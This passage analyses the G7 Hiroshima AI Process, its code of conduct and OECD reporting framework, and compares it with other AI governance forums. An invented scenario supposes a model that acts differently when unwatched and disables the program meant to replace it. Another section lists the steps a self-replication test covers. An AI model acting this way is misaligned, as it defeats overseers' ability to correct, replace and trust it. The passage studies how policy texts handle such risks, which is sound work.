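Japan brought AI to the G7 in April 2016, when its communications minister proposed shared guidelines for AI research at the digital ministers' meeting in Takamatsu, according to 上河辺 (2023), in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*. CAIDP's *G7 and Artificial Intelligence* records that she presented eight principles and called for rules that would keep AI networks "controllable by human beings". The later OECD principles are similar, but many others shaped them, so CAIDP overstates Japan's role when it writes that the Japanese proposals became the OECD principles. At Charlevoix in June 2018, the G7 leaders endorsed a common vision of human-centred AI. Canada and France had just announced the expert panel that the United States refused to back in 2019. The leaders called for a human-centred approach again at the UK-hosted summit in 2021. These statements concerned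 AI in general and did not single out the most capable models.

### The request from Hiroshima

ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, and Japan took over the G7 chair two months later. The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April 2023. Carrier Management (2023) reported that they wanted any rules to "preserve an open and enabling environment" for AI and accepted that members would choose different policy instruments. The EU was completing the AI Act, Japan had no plans for a law on generative AI, and the United States relied mainly on voluntary measures, according to Malgieri and Kamath (2023), in *Generative AI*. The ministers therefore aimed for interoperability, so that a company could satisfy several countries' rules without repeating all its compliance work in each one.

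They also agreed to hold G7 talks on generative AI. *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, summarises the topics as governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. Three weeks later, on 20 May, the leaders adopted almost the same list in paragraph 38 of their Hiroshima communiqué. They told ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI Process, and to hold discussions by the end of the year in co-operation with the OECD and GPAI.

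In the five months after the leaders' request, ministers and officials added a code of conduct and the topics of weapons and loss of control, none of which the leaders had asked for.

### What the members feared most

The communiqué called for an immediate stocktaking of generative AI, so the OECD sent the G7 members a questionnaire. It published the results in September as *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), and described them as a snapshot of the first half of the year that would help members find common priorities.

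Canada's privacy commissioner told the country's parliament that disinformation was the highest risk, followed by copyright infringement, privacy, and bias and discrimination, according to openparliament.ca. The commissioner had a professional interest in stressing privacy, but the ministers' own summary of the results is similar. In their 7 September statement (G7, 2023), they named transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety as key areas of concern. They did not present the list as a ranking, although safety came last. The list did not include the alignment of AI systems with human intentions. The ministers named productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, healthcare and the climate as opportunities.

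The questionnaire's design may have influenced this result. If the G7 members chose five items from a ready-made list, as the OECD's adherents did in December, a government that thought an AI-assisted biological attack improbable but catastrophic could easily have used all five choices on problems its officials already dealt with every week. The results show what the members considered pressing in early 2023 but are a poor guide to how bad the members thought each outcome could be. With so few respondents, small differences between neighbouring items also mean little.

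The final code starts with weapons, which the questionnaire alone would not have led a reader to expect. It also covers disinformation, copyright and privacy, as the questionnaire had suggested it would.

### From ten draft principles to eleven actions

At their online meeting on 7 September, the ministers called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and published ten principles it might contain. According to Malgieri and Kamath, officials based the final texts on European and American drafts. The European Commission surveyed interested organisations in October, which gave people outside government little time to influence the result.

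On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). The principles are eleven points with short explanations. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats these points as actions and describes in more detail how to carry them out.

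| Action in the code | Difference from the September draft |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and use | The draft asked for safety measures before release and named no particular dangers |
| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release | The draft covered vulnerabilities only |
| 3. Publicly report what systems can do, their limits and their proper uses | Little change |
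| 4. Share information and report incidents to industry, governments, civil society and researchers | Incidents are new |
| 5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management | Little change |
| 6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders | Physical security is new |
| 7. Give users ways to identify AI content, such as watermarks, where technically feasible | The condition is new |
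| 8. Give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks | Security replaces environmental risks |
| 9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education | Little change |
| 10. Help develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate | The condition is new |
| 11. Control the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property | New as a separate action |

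Most of the changes broadened the draft. Action 6 matters particularly for frontier models because it covers protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The code is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may endorse it. The G7 governments offered it as guidance while they worked on more lasting rules, and each may implement it in its own way. Anthropic announced in November 2023 that the code would inform how it developed and released its models, according to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024).

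### The risks that developers should test for

Under Action 1, developers should combine their own tests with independent outside ones, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do something harmful. They should test in secure environments at several points in a system's life, above all before release. They should also keep records of datasets, processes and decisions, as under the OECD's safety principle. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) reproduces the list of risks that deserve attention:

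- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model that makes weapons easier to develop or obtain, including for groups other than states;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software;
- risks to health and safety, including systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
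- societal risks, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- an event that sets off a chain reaction and seriously harms a whole city, community or field of activity.

In the entry on cyber capabilities, the G7 accepted that a developer might have good reasons to include them in a model, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help a bank repair its systems as well as help a criminal break into them. The code does not explain how to weigh the two uses.

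Self-replication is the item closest to loss-of-control risk. To test for it, researchers can give a model tools and a computer and see how many of the necessary steps it completes: obtaining money, renting another server, moving its weights there and starting a working copy. Such tests were already possible in 2023. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* mentions the Alignment Research Center, an American organisation that had worked with Anthropic.

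Information Age went too far in interpreting the passage as a tacit endorsement of the view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does. A government can want developers to check for an ability without believing that a disaster is likely, and the same list includes ordinary discrimination. The code covers only part of the loss-of-control problem. It does not include testing whether a model deceives its testers or resists being switched off, and none of its actions addresses gradual loss of control.

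The G7 left developers a great deal of discretion. They should give these risks attention "as appropriate", and they choose the tests. The G7 set no test result at which a developer must stop training or withhold a model. It said organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but it did not define "substantial", just as the OECD did not define "unreasonable" in its safety principle.

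### Wording from Washington

Much of Action 1 came from the United States. On 21 July 2023 the White House published voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which included a list of risks for red-teaming. Action 1's list shares several phrases with it almost word for word, including the one about lower barriers to weapons development and the qualification about defensive uses of cyber capabilities.

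| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Nuclear risks and non-state actors added |
| Cyber | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | The same |
| Tools | Control of physical systems | Interference with critical infrastructure added |
| Replication | Models that copy themselves | Models that train other models added |
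| Society | Bias and discrimination | Privacy, disinformation, human rights and democratic values added |
| Chain reactions | Not mentioned | Included |
| Attention due | "Significant attention" | Attention "as appropriate" |
| Models covered | Generative models more powerful than any then available | The most advanced AI systems |

The G7's list is longer than the American companies', but its instruction is weaker. The companies' promise to test covered only models more advanced than those already on the market, while developers following the G7 code should also consider the most advanced systems in use.

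Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised the code for extending the July commitments beyond the United States. Inflection was one of the seven companies that had made those commitments, so it was partly praising its own promise. The origin of the wording helps explain how seven governments with different approaches could agree so quickly, because the leading American developers had already accepted the most difficult part. The code therefore called for little new testing from those developers. Its main addition was to apply similar expectations to companies elsewhere, such as in Japan and Europe, which had made no promise to the White House.

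*Securing the Future of GenAI* notes that the United States had long preferred to work on AI with like-minded democracies, through the G7, the OECD and GPAI. In the Hiroshima process, one such group could adopt American wording within a few months and without a treaty.

### Two days before the summit

The G7 had dealt with frontier risk in its code of conduct before the UK summit. The code covered misuse in detail and included one important sign of loss of control. Published two days before the Bletchley Declaration, it already contained a list of dangerous capabilities backed by several governments.

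The dates do not show that the G7 came up with the idea independently. The United Kingdom announced its summit in June and, as a G7 member, took part in the Hiroshima process while preparing for Bletchley. Officials in both efforts knew about the July commitments, and the G7 leaders wrote in their statement that they looked forward to the summit. The two texts are better understood as products of the same few months of concern, with many of the same governments behind them.

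There was still a gap, but a narrower one than claimed. The G7 left testing to developers and to outsiders the developers chose. No government committed to examining a model itself, and the members did not set up a joint scientific assessment of the dangers. Their own questionnaire suggested that they did not consider those dangers the most pressing. China was not involved. A summit could therefore still add something, even though the list of risks was already written.

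### The policy framework of December

The leaders had told ministers to finish a broader package by the end of the year. The ministers agreed on the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December, and the leaders endorsed it soon afterwards. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call it the first policy package on AI that the leaders of the G7 democracies had agreed on. The framework has four parts: the OECD's report on generative AI, guiding principles, the code of conduct, and joint projects.

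The main new text was a set of guiding principles for everyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI. It kept the eleven October principles, which each group should apply where relevant, and added a twelfth on responsible use. Under the twelfth, organisations should improve digital literacy and share information about emerging risks. A hospital that buys a model can do this, but it usually cannot protect the model's weights or test whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The main safeguards against frontier risk therefore still depended on the developers.

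### Objections and replies

Malgieri and Kamath warned in November 2023 that governments might not follow through on many international AI initiatives, since they could sign "lofty declarations" whose effect would become clear only later. They also thought it risky to rely on companies to regulate themselves, because commercial interests might outweigh social ones. They suggested that the G7 borrow from the EU's approach and focus limited obligations on high-risk uses of general-purpose models.

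Rules for particular uses would do little about a model that helps with weapons. Tests before release matter more for that risk, so it is a more serious weakness that the G7's tests are voluntary. If six developers test carefully and a seventh releases an equally capable model without testing it, an attacker can use the seventh developer's model.

The best argument for the G7's voluntary code is that it was quick to produce. The EU did not adopt its AI Act until 2024, and most other members had no comparable law. The code could influence developers in the meantime and give officials a starting point for later rules. Neither benefit is guaranteed, and governments may feel less urgency to pass laws once companies have promised to behave well.

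The text is also vague, including on the older harms. *The Gender Code* (2025) points out that neither the guiding principles nor the code mentions gender. They do cover fairness and harmful bias, which implies that developers should check for discrimination against women, but a developer who tests only for racial bias could still claim to follow them. The G7 had a reason to leave out detailed methods, since a test that is hard for the models of 2023 may be trivial two years later. But it could still have asked developers to publish the result of each test, whichever method they used.

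In October 2023 the G7 had no way of monitoring whether companies followed the code, so critics could also say that nobody would check. The G7 had promised to develop monitoring and later did so through the OECD. The resulting reports are the best evidence of how much the code has achieved.

The last common complaint is that seven rich states wrote rules for everyone. Japan responded with a Friends Group of governments that support the process. By January 2026 it had 57 countries and one region, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, and 27 international organisations and companies had joined a related group of partners. Members of the Friends Group adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, as CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records. Support from so many countries matters somewhat, but they joined after the G7 had finished the text, and joining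 is easier than changing it.

### The reporting framework

G7 ministers meeting in Trento in March 2024 agreed to develop a way of monitoring the code with the OECD's help. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it that summer with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The monitoring framework opened on 7 February 2025, fifteen months after the code and a few days before the Paris AI summit.

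Organisations answered 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk evaluation to watermarks. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name. Taking part does not show that an organisation complies with any other rules.

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, in spring 2025. The total reached 24 by late November and 25 by the end of the year. CAIDP still counted 25 on 4 May 2026, so no new participant had joined in more than four months. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called the figure modest for a G7 initiative, which seems fair.

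Several of the most important developers took part. WAM's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) reported that the OECD named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Bogen and colleagues also list Amazon. Of the 24 organisations in their study, nine were Japanese, seven were American, two each were Canadian and German, and one each came from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, although all three governments had agreed the code, so the French developer Mistral was missing. Salesforce and the five companies above account for six of the seven American reports, so at least one of Meta and xAI was missing too.

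Chinese companies cannot take part, because a participant must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the OECD Recommendation, and China meets none of these conditions. The framework therefore excludes developers whose models people in G7 countries can use.

### What the reports contained

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first 20 reports. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial tests and AI tools that help researchers understand a model's behaviour. Large technology companies had more advanced practices, especially in assessing risks to society as a whole. Watermarks and other means of tracing content were still uncommon outside some large firms.

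These findings describe what companies chose to write about themselves. Bogen and colleagues, mainly from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American policy organisations, were more critical. They read 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or observed the framework. They concluded that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show how well these worked. Many did not clearly distinguish measures already in place from planned ones.

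Some of this was due to how the questions were written. Many were about whether an organisation did something, so a company could answer yes, describe its policy and leave out the results. The reports also differed in scope. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and one concentrated on its models. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. A customer comparing two companies would often have been unable to tell which had tested more thoroughly for cyber capabilities.

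Developers of foundation models had the most to explain and the largest staffs, yet some gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to their own safety policies and to system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models. A link can lead to better information than a short answer would contain, but the company may change the linked page, which makes it difficult to compare one year's practice with the next. Telecommunications and IT services companies described their ethics committees and security rules thoroughly but had little to say about frontier models.

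The process had some use inside companies. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, and OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* describes five audiences the companies had in mind, including international bodies and policy makers. Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report helped organisations clarify responsibilities and notice gaps in their policies. These benefits are reasonable for a first attempt, but they are not evidence that any company tested a model for weapons risks because the G7 had asked it to. The companies that had made the July 2023 commitments would have had reasons to test without the code.

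Organisations also had little incentive to take part. Fewer than half of the seventeen that had helped to design the framework submitted a report. Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments might reward good reports when they buy AI or award funding. They also wanted companies to state which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked.

### Version 2.0 and the G7 in 2026

By then the G7 leaders had turned to other aspects of AI. At Kananaskis in June 2025, under Canada's chairmanship, they issued a statement on AI and prosperity that dealt mainly with adoption by governments and small firms. France took the chair in 2026, and in February CAIDP urged it to commit members to mandatory human rights impact assessments and independent oversight of high-risk systems.

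The main change to the Hiroshima process in 2026 was a more modest one, a revision of its reporting framework. The OECD released version 2.0 on 28 May, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*, around the time of a G7 digital ministers' meeting. The new version keeps the seven sections, but many questions now combine tick boxes with written answers. Model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI no longer answer exactly the same questions, and the OECD added material on AI agents. By the launch, more than 50 companies had pledged to report, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026).

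The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, published in November. That is more than in the whole of 2025. The figure does not show how many frontier developers joined, because the OECD designed the new version particularly for small and medium-sized firms. It also cannot simply be added to the 25 earlier reports, because the OECD asks participants to update theirs every year. The tick boxes should make it easier to count how many organisations claim to follow a practice, but they do not make those claims easier to check.

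The 2026 leaders' summit does not appear to have changed the basis of the process. In November the OECD still described reporting as voluntary, and the code still listed the same eleven actions as in October 2023. The OECD will include reports submitted by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

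## One dangerous model, five forums: how the texts, mandates and memberships differed

The five forums' texts share much of their vocabulary, and their lists of values are hard to tell apart. The differences are easier to see when a company with a particular problem looks to each text for guidance. The following invented example is set on 31 October 2023, the day after the G7 released its code and the day before the Bletchley summit.

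### A model that helps with a biological attack

A company in London has trained a general-purpose model and plans to release it in three weeks. Biologists hired by the company to look for dangerous abilities have found one, which nobody outside the company knows about. The model gives real help to someone planning a biological attack, by noticing mistakes in the plan and suggesting corrections that the biologists could not find with a search engine.

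The company is in London because the United Kingdom took part in all five forums. The example leaves out national law, which could matter more to a real company. President Biden, for instance, issued an executive order on AI the day the G7 released its code, according to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*.

| Forum | Whom the text addresses | What they should do about the model | Who outside the company would learn of it | What follows if they do nothing |
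|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Governments that adhere, and "AI actors" such as the company | Guard against foreseeable misuse, manage the risk, keep records | Nobody in particular | Other governments may question the British government; nothing happens to the company |
| G20 | AI actors, a term the annex does not define | The same as under the OECD principles | Nobody in particular | Nothing |
| GPAI | Nobody; its reports are advice | Nothing | Nobody, unless the company tells GPAI's experts | Nothing |
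| Council of Europe | States | Nothing yet; under the July draft, make the company assess and reduce the risk | Nobody yet; under the draft, possibly a national authority and other parties | Nothing yet; under the draft, a domestic supervisory body could step in |
| G7 | Developers | Test for biological risks, reduce them, protect the model weights | Other developers; public authorities "as appropriate"; the public after a release | No penalty, and no monitoring yet |

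The forums differ most over who would hear of the discovery. Under the OECD and G20 principles, the company should keep records so that it can respond to inquiries, but neither forum gave anyone the job of inquiring. Their transparency principle is mainly for people who interact with an AI system or are harmed by its decisions, such as an applicant refused a loan by a bank's software. The victims of an epidemic may never have used the model and would have no way of knowing that it had contributed.

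Only the G7 dealt directly with a discovery of this kind. Under Action 4 of its code, developers should share information about "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" with one another and, as appropriate, with public authorities. But the G7 named no authority and set no deadline. It also asked that reporting safeguard intellectual property, which developers could cite as a reason to disclose little.

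Under the code, developers should publish a transparency report, including red-teaming results, for every significant new release. If the London company shelves its model, this part of the code does not apply, and a rival about to release a similar model may get no warning. If the company does publish a report, it has to decide how much detail would inform the public without helping an attacker, and the code has no guidance on that.

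The code also comes closest to forbidding the release. Under it, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI systems in ways that "facilitate terrorism", and the G7 did not qualify this sentence with "as appropriate". The company could reply that releasing the model does not facilitate terrorism because it has added a filter that refuses dangerous questions about biology. The code gives nobody the power to overrule the company if it tests the filter itself, judges it good enough and releases the model on schedule.

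In October 2023, the Council of Europe's draft treaty bound no one. If it had been in force, the British government would have had to make the company act. No other forum was working on a text that could lead to compulsion. The British government was one of those that later threatened not to sign if the treaty covered companies.

GPAI offers almost no answers because its job was to run research projects. Its experts could have helped the company design better tests if the member governments had chosen the subject.

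The company would not face contradictory instructions, since carrying out the G7 code in full would also satisfy the safety principle that the OECD and the G20 share, though following that principle alone would not fulfil the code. Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex, meaning overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no hierarchy among them. A company can therefore cite the least demanding text and truthfully say that it follows international principles.

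### A model that resists correction

Now suppose the biologists find nothing, but the company's engineers find a problem. They have been retraining the model to stop it from taking actions nobody requested. It behaves well in tests but takes such actions again whenever nothing indicates that it is being watched. In one trial, it disables the program that was about to replace it.

The OECD and G20 provisions on misuse no longer apply, because nobody is misusing the model. Under both sets of principles, AI systems should still "function appropriately", and a model that evades retraining plainly does not. In 2023 the company would know that it had a problem but would find little in either text about what to do. The OECD added a clause on overriding and decommissioning AI systems in May 2024, so a company that made the same discovery later could turn to that clause, which the G20 annex lacks.

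The Council of Europe's draft would be harder to apply. A biological attack threatens the right to life, which gives a government a clear reason to treat the first model as a human rights matter. The second model has not harmed anyone and is still in the laboratory. Because the draft largely excluded research and development, the government would have to argue that the tests themselves endangered people.

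The G7 code is less specific about this case. Its list has biological risks near the top but omits resistance to correction, and the closest item is self-copying. The sentence about terrorism no longer applies, although organisations should still avoid "substantial risks to safety". Who would learn of the discovery doesn't change, because Action 4 covers unintended capabilities. Under Action 6, developers should store weights in a secure environment with limited access. This is mainly a defence against thieves and disloyal staff, but it might also make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

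GPAI's answers do not change, and neither do the consequences of doing nothing under any of the five texts.

A model that resists correction also needs safeguards earlier than the biology model, because it could do damage from the company's own computers while engineers are still testing it. The biology model becomes dangerous when outsiders get hold of it, through a release or a theft, so a good test just before release may be early enough. The OECD and G7 texts both cover development as well as release, but neither specifies when engineers should stop an experiment.

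### Mandate, addressee and legal force

| Forum | Purpose | Legal force in October 2023 | Who checks | Military and national-security uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Economic and social policy | Political commitment by governments | OECD staff and a committee, using governments' reports | Not mentioned |
| G20 | Leaders' and ministers' economic priorities | Non-binding principles | Nobody official | Not mentioned |
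| GPAI | Research and practical projects | None | Not applicable | No work on national defence |
| Council of Europe | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | None; the treaty would bind states that joined | Under the draft, domestic bodies and a conference of the parties | Under the draft, states could depart from the principles for security and defence |
| G7 | Leaders' political priorities | Voluntary guidance for developers | Nobody yet; the G7 promised monitoring | Not mentioned |

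Each forum's purpose would affect how it described the London company's first discovery. In 2019 OECD governments wrote of turning trustworthiness into a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace". In these terms, a model that helps terrorists threatens the public trust on which AI adoption depends. The Council of Europe would begin with the right to life and the state's duty to protect it. The G7 and the G20 have no fixed subject, so their leaders take up whatever seems urgent. This is how biological weapons could enter a G7 text on AI within five months, and why a later chair can move on to something else.

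A forum's purpose does not fully explain whether it dealt with weapons. The G7 and the G20 both work through leaders and ministers, have no permanent staff and issue non-binding texts on AI, yet only the G7 listed biological risks. Membership is the obvious difference, since seven like-minded governments can agree on a list of dangers more easily than a group that includes China, Russia and the United States. But the G7 also had a ready-made list from the American companies and a deadline from its leaders for work on generative AI, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of membership.

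Despite its small membership, the G7 named dangerous capabilities without setting limits on them. PACE attributed the "very general and abstract provisions" of the Council of Europe's treaty to the diverse legal and political traditions of the negotiating states, but that explanation fits the G7 less well. The G7 more likely set no limits because nobody in 2023 had tests reliable enough to base them on.

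A forum could act faster by addressing companies, but only states could compel them to comply. The G7 could address the London company immediately because its voluntary code needed no legislation, but it could not bind the company's competitors. The Council of Europe addressed states, which can make every company in their territory obey the same rule, but only after negotiating and ratifying a treaty and passing legislation. The OECD addressed both governments and companies, although only governments had agreed to its principles.

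Companies, researchers and campaigners took part in much of this work, but they had less control over it than governments. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiations and the implementation of non-binding commitments on AI. The G7 code fits his argument because governments decided what went into it and how much monitoring to add later, while relying on developers to carry it out.

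In October 2023, the most specific text on biological weapons was voluntary, and the only text meant to be legally binding was a draft that did not mention them. As a result, no single forum's text gave the London company both detailed instructions and a legal obligation. This need not be a general rule, since the EU later wrote binding obligations for the most capable models.

Monitoring had a similar gap. The OECD had the best-established system, a twice-yearly survey of national policies, but it covers only what governments do. Its database could include a British grant for biological security research, but not the London company's model, however dangerous the model was.

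General ratings of the forums can hide such differences. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), a draft study of an organisation that China has proposed, scores fifteen AI institutions and texts, including those of every forum here except the G20. One index adds up each text's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracts its emphasis on rights and safety. The Council of Europe's treaty and the G7 code both score −1.5, although the treaty is concerned with legal remedies and the code includes tests for weapons risks. The London company would have received very different guidance from the two. The index misses this difference because it combines rights and safety, which makes sense for the study's purpose of contrasting Western bodies with China's proposal.

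### Military and national-security uses

The civilian forums offer even less if the company's first customer is a defence ministry that wants the model for research on protecting soldiers from disease. GPAI could not work on defence, and the Council of Europe's July draft allowed the government to depart from the draft's principles.

The OECD, G20 and G7 texts have no military clause. Without an exemption, their principles arguably cover a defence laboratory, and the G7 listed the public sector among those that might endorse its code. The G7's entry on weapons also covers states, because it describes risks "including for non-state actors". But no government promised in these texts to apply them to its armed forces or intelligence services, and a defence ministry could easily treat the lack of a military clause as permission to ignore them.

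The Council of Europe's parliamentarians tried to narrow the draft AI treaty's exemption for national security. In April 2024 they proposed requiring national security activities to comply with international human rights law, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The draft was already finished by then, and the treaty that governments adopted the following month still excluded national defence.

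Governments discussed military AI elsewhere. Natorski describes summits on responsible AI in the military domain and UN talks on autonomous weapons. Separate forums are reasonable for a drone or a targeting system but less suitable for a general-purpose model, because a pharmaceutical company and a defence ministry can use the same weights. The two may then face different rules even though the model's dangerous ability is the same.

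### Eight countries and five forums

Where the company is based also matters. The table below gives the position of eight countries at the end of 2023, based on the OECD's December list of adherents and GPAI's list of its 29 members.

| Country | OECD Recommendation | G20 | GPAI | Council of Europe treaty | G7 | Bletchley summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OECD member | Yes | Yes | Negotiated as a non-member | Yes | Yes |
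| United Kingdom | OECD member | Yes | Yes | Council of Europe member | Yes | Host |
| Japan | OECD member | Yes | Yes | Negotiated as a non-member | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Adherent from outside the OECD | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kenya | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

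The last column relies on two UK government publications, the list of confirmed attendees released on 31 October and *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which names the countries represented. The two match for all eight countries in the table but differ elsewhere. Chile appears only in the declaration, and New Zealand was on the attendance list but joined the declaration a year later.

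If the company were in Shanghai instead of London, its government would have supported only the G20 annex, which had the least follow-up of the four texts that existed then. The G7 code was meant to promote safe AI worldwide, so a Chinese company could choose to follow it. But China did not help write the code, and the G7 governments could hardly expect Chinese officials to enforce it.

Brazil and India had more ties to the forums than China did, but neither belonged to the ones that produced the G7 code and the draft treaty. Both belonged to the G20 and to GPAI, where they could influence research projects. Brazil had also accepted the OECD principles, but had no vote in the organisation that could change them.

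Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates attended the Bletchley summit but belonged to none of the five forums. The African Union's new seat in the G20 gave Kenya indirect representation there, but too late to affect the principles. If someone used the London model to start an epidemic, Kenya might suffer as much as any G7 country.

This breadth was the summit's clearest difference from the G7. Guey and colleagues rated Bletchley's membership broader than those of the other four forums they scored, but they rated it lowest for formal organisation. They measured this by whether a body had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Bletchley scored two out of five, the G7 process three, and the OECD, GPAI and the Council of Europe four each.

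### The UN count of seven and 118

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) compares participation across all 193 UN member states. The advisory body sampled seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles of 2019;
- the G20 AI principles of 2019;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty between 2022 and 2024;
- GPAI's ministerial declaration of 2022;
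- a G7 ministers' statement of 2023;
- the Bletchley Declaration of 2023;
- the ministerial declaration from the Seoul summit of 2024.

The seven members of the G7 were party to all of them, 14 other countries to between four and six, 54 to between one and three, and 118 to none. The 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 countries, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one in Eastern Europe, and none in the group of Western European and other states.

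The advisory body chose what it called prominent initiatives that crossed regions, and left out regional ones such as the African Union's. It counted a country if its government had endorsed the relevant text, but membership of the European Union or the African Union alone was not enough. It did not explain why it chose these seven initiatives over others.

Only seven countries belong to the G7, so no more than seven could be party to every initiative in the sample, however open the others were. The figure of seven therefore shows only that every G7 country had joined the other six initiatives.

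The figure of 118 is more informative, although it depends heavily on the sample. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence excluded from its sample UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, which it considered the only initiatives with a global reach. Most or all of the 118 countries took part in at least one of these. The count therefore shows only that they were absent from the main discussions outside the UN. The advisory body was recommending new UN institutions, so it had a reason to draw attention to this absence.

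Almost no European country appears among the 118, partly because the analysis includes the Council of Europe's drafting group, which was open to all 46 members of the organisation, including several very small states. Taking part in a negotiation is a weaker commitment than endorsing its outcome, and most of the negotiating states have still not signed the treaty.

The sample also includes the declarations from both AI summits. Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates appear to be outside the group of 118 only because they attended. Without the two declarations, at least 123 countries would have been party to nothing in the sample. That is a better estimate of how many countries the older forums had left out, and the summits improved on it only modestly.

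The count does not measure a country's influence or how much AI development takes place there. A country that joined late, or attended without changing the text, counts the same as one that wrote the first draft. In draft slides on the count, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence noted that nine of the 118 countries were among the top 60 AI nations, so the other 109 were not.

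Their absence could matter for frontier risk within a few years. Few companies could train a model like the London company's in 2023, so agreement among those companies' governments might seem enough. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence accepted that selective groups were understandable at an early stage, when governments were still experimenting. It also observed that the cost of any given AI system falls over time, even as the most advanced systems become more expensive. An ability that only one company has today may therefore be within reach of developers in many more countries a few years later, including countries whose governments never agreed to limit it.

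## What the UK summit claimed for itself and what it left to others

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day he was due to meet President Biden in Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* seems to describe a meeting of friendly countries. It refers to "likeminded allies" and to recent discussions at the G7, the OECD and GPAI, and does not mention inviting China. The government also claimed that leaving the European Union let Britain act more quickly on AI.

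The summit's guest list was still open in July, when The National published *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023). On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit, and Sunak's two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began talks with other countries and AI companies. Three days later the government renamed its £100 million expert team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, as the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the new name reflected the team's role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security.

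Sunak had trouble attracting other leaders. On 26 October, the Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, noted that the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, had confirmed only that day that she would come, and that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had still not confirmed.

### The argument for a separate summit

The UK government made its fullest case in the official introduction to the summit. It argued that frontier models, already hard to predict, might soon become many times more powerful and would by default be available to a wide range of people, including hostile ones. It concluded that misuse and loss of control therefore needed their own urgent international conversation. It considered misinformation, bias and mass automation "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home, and said the summit would be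 "complementary and not duplicative".

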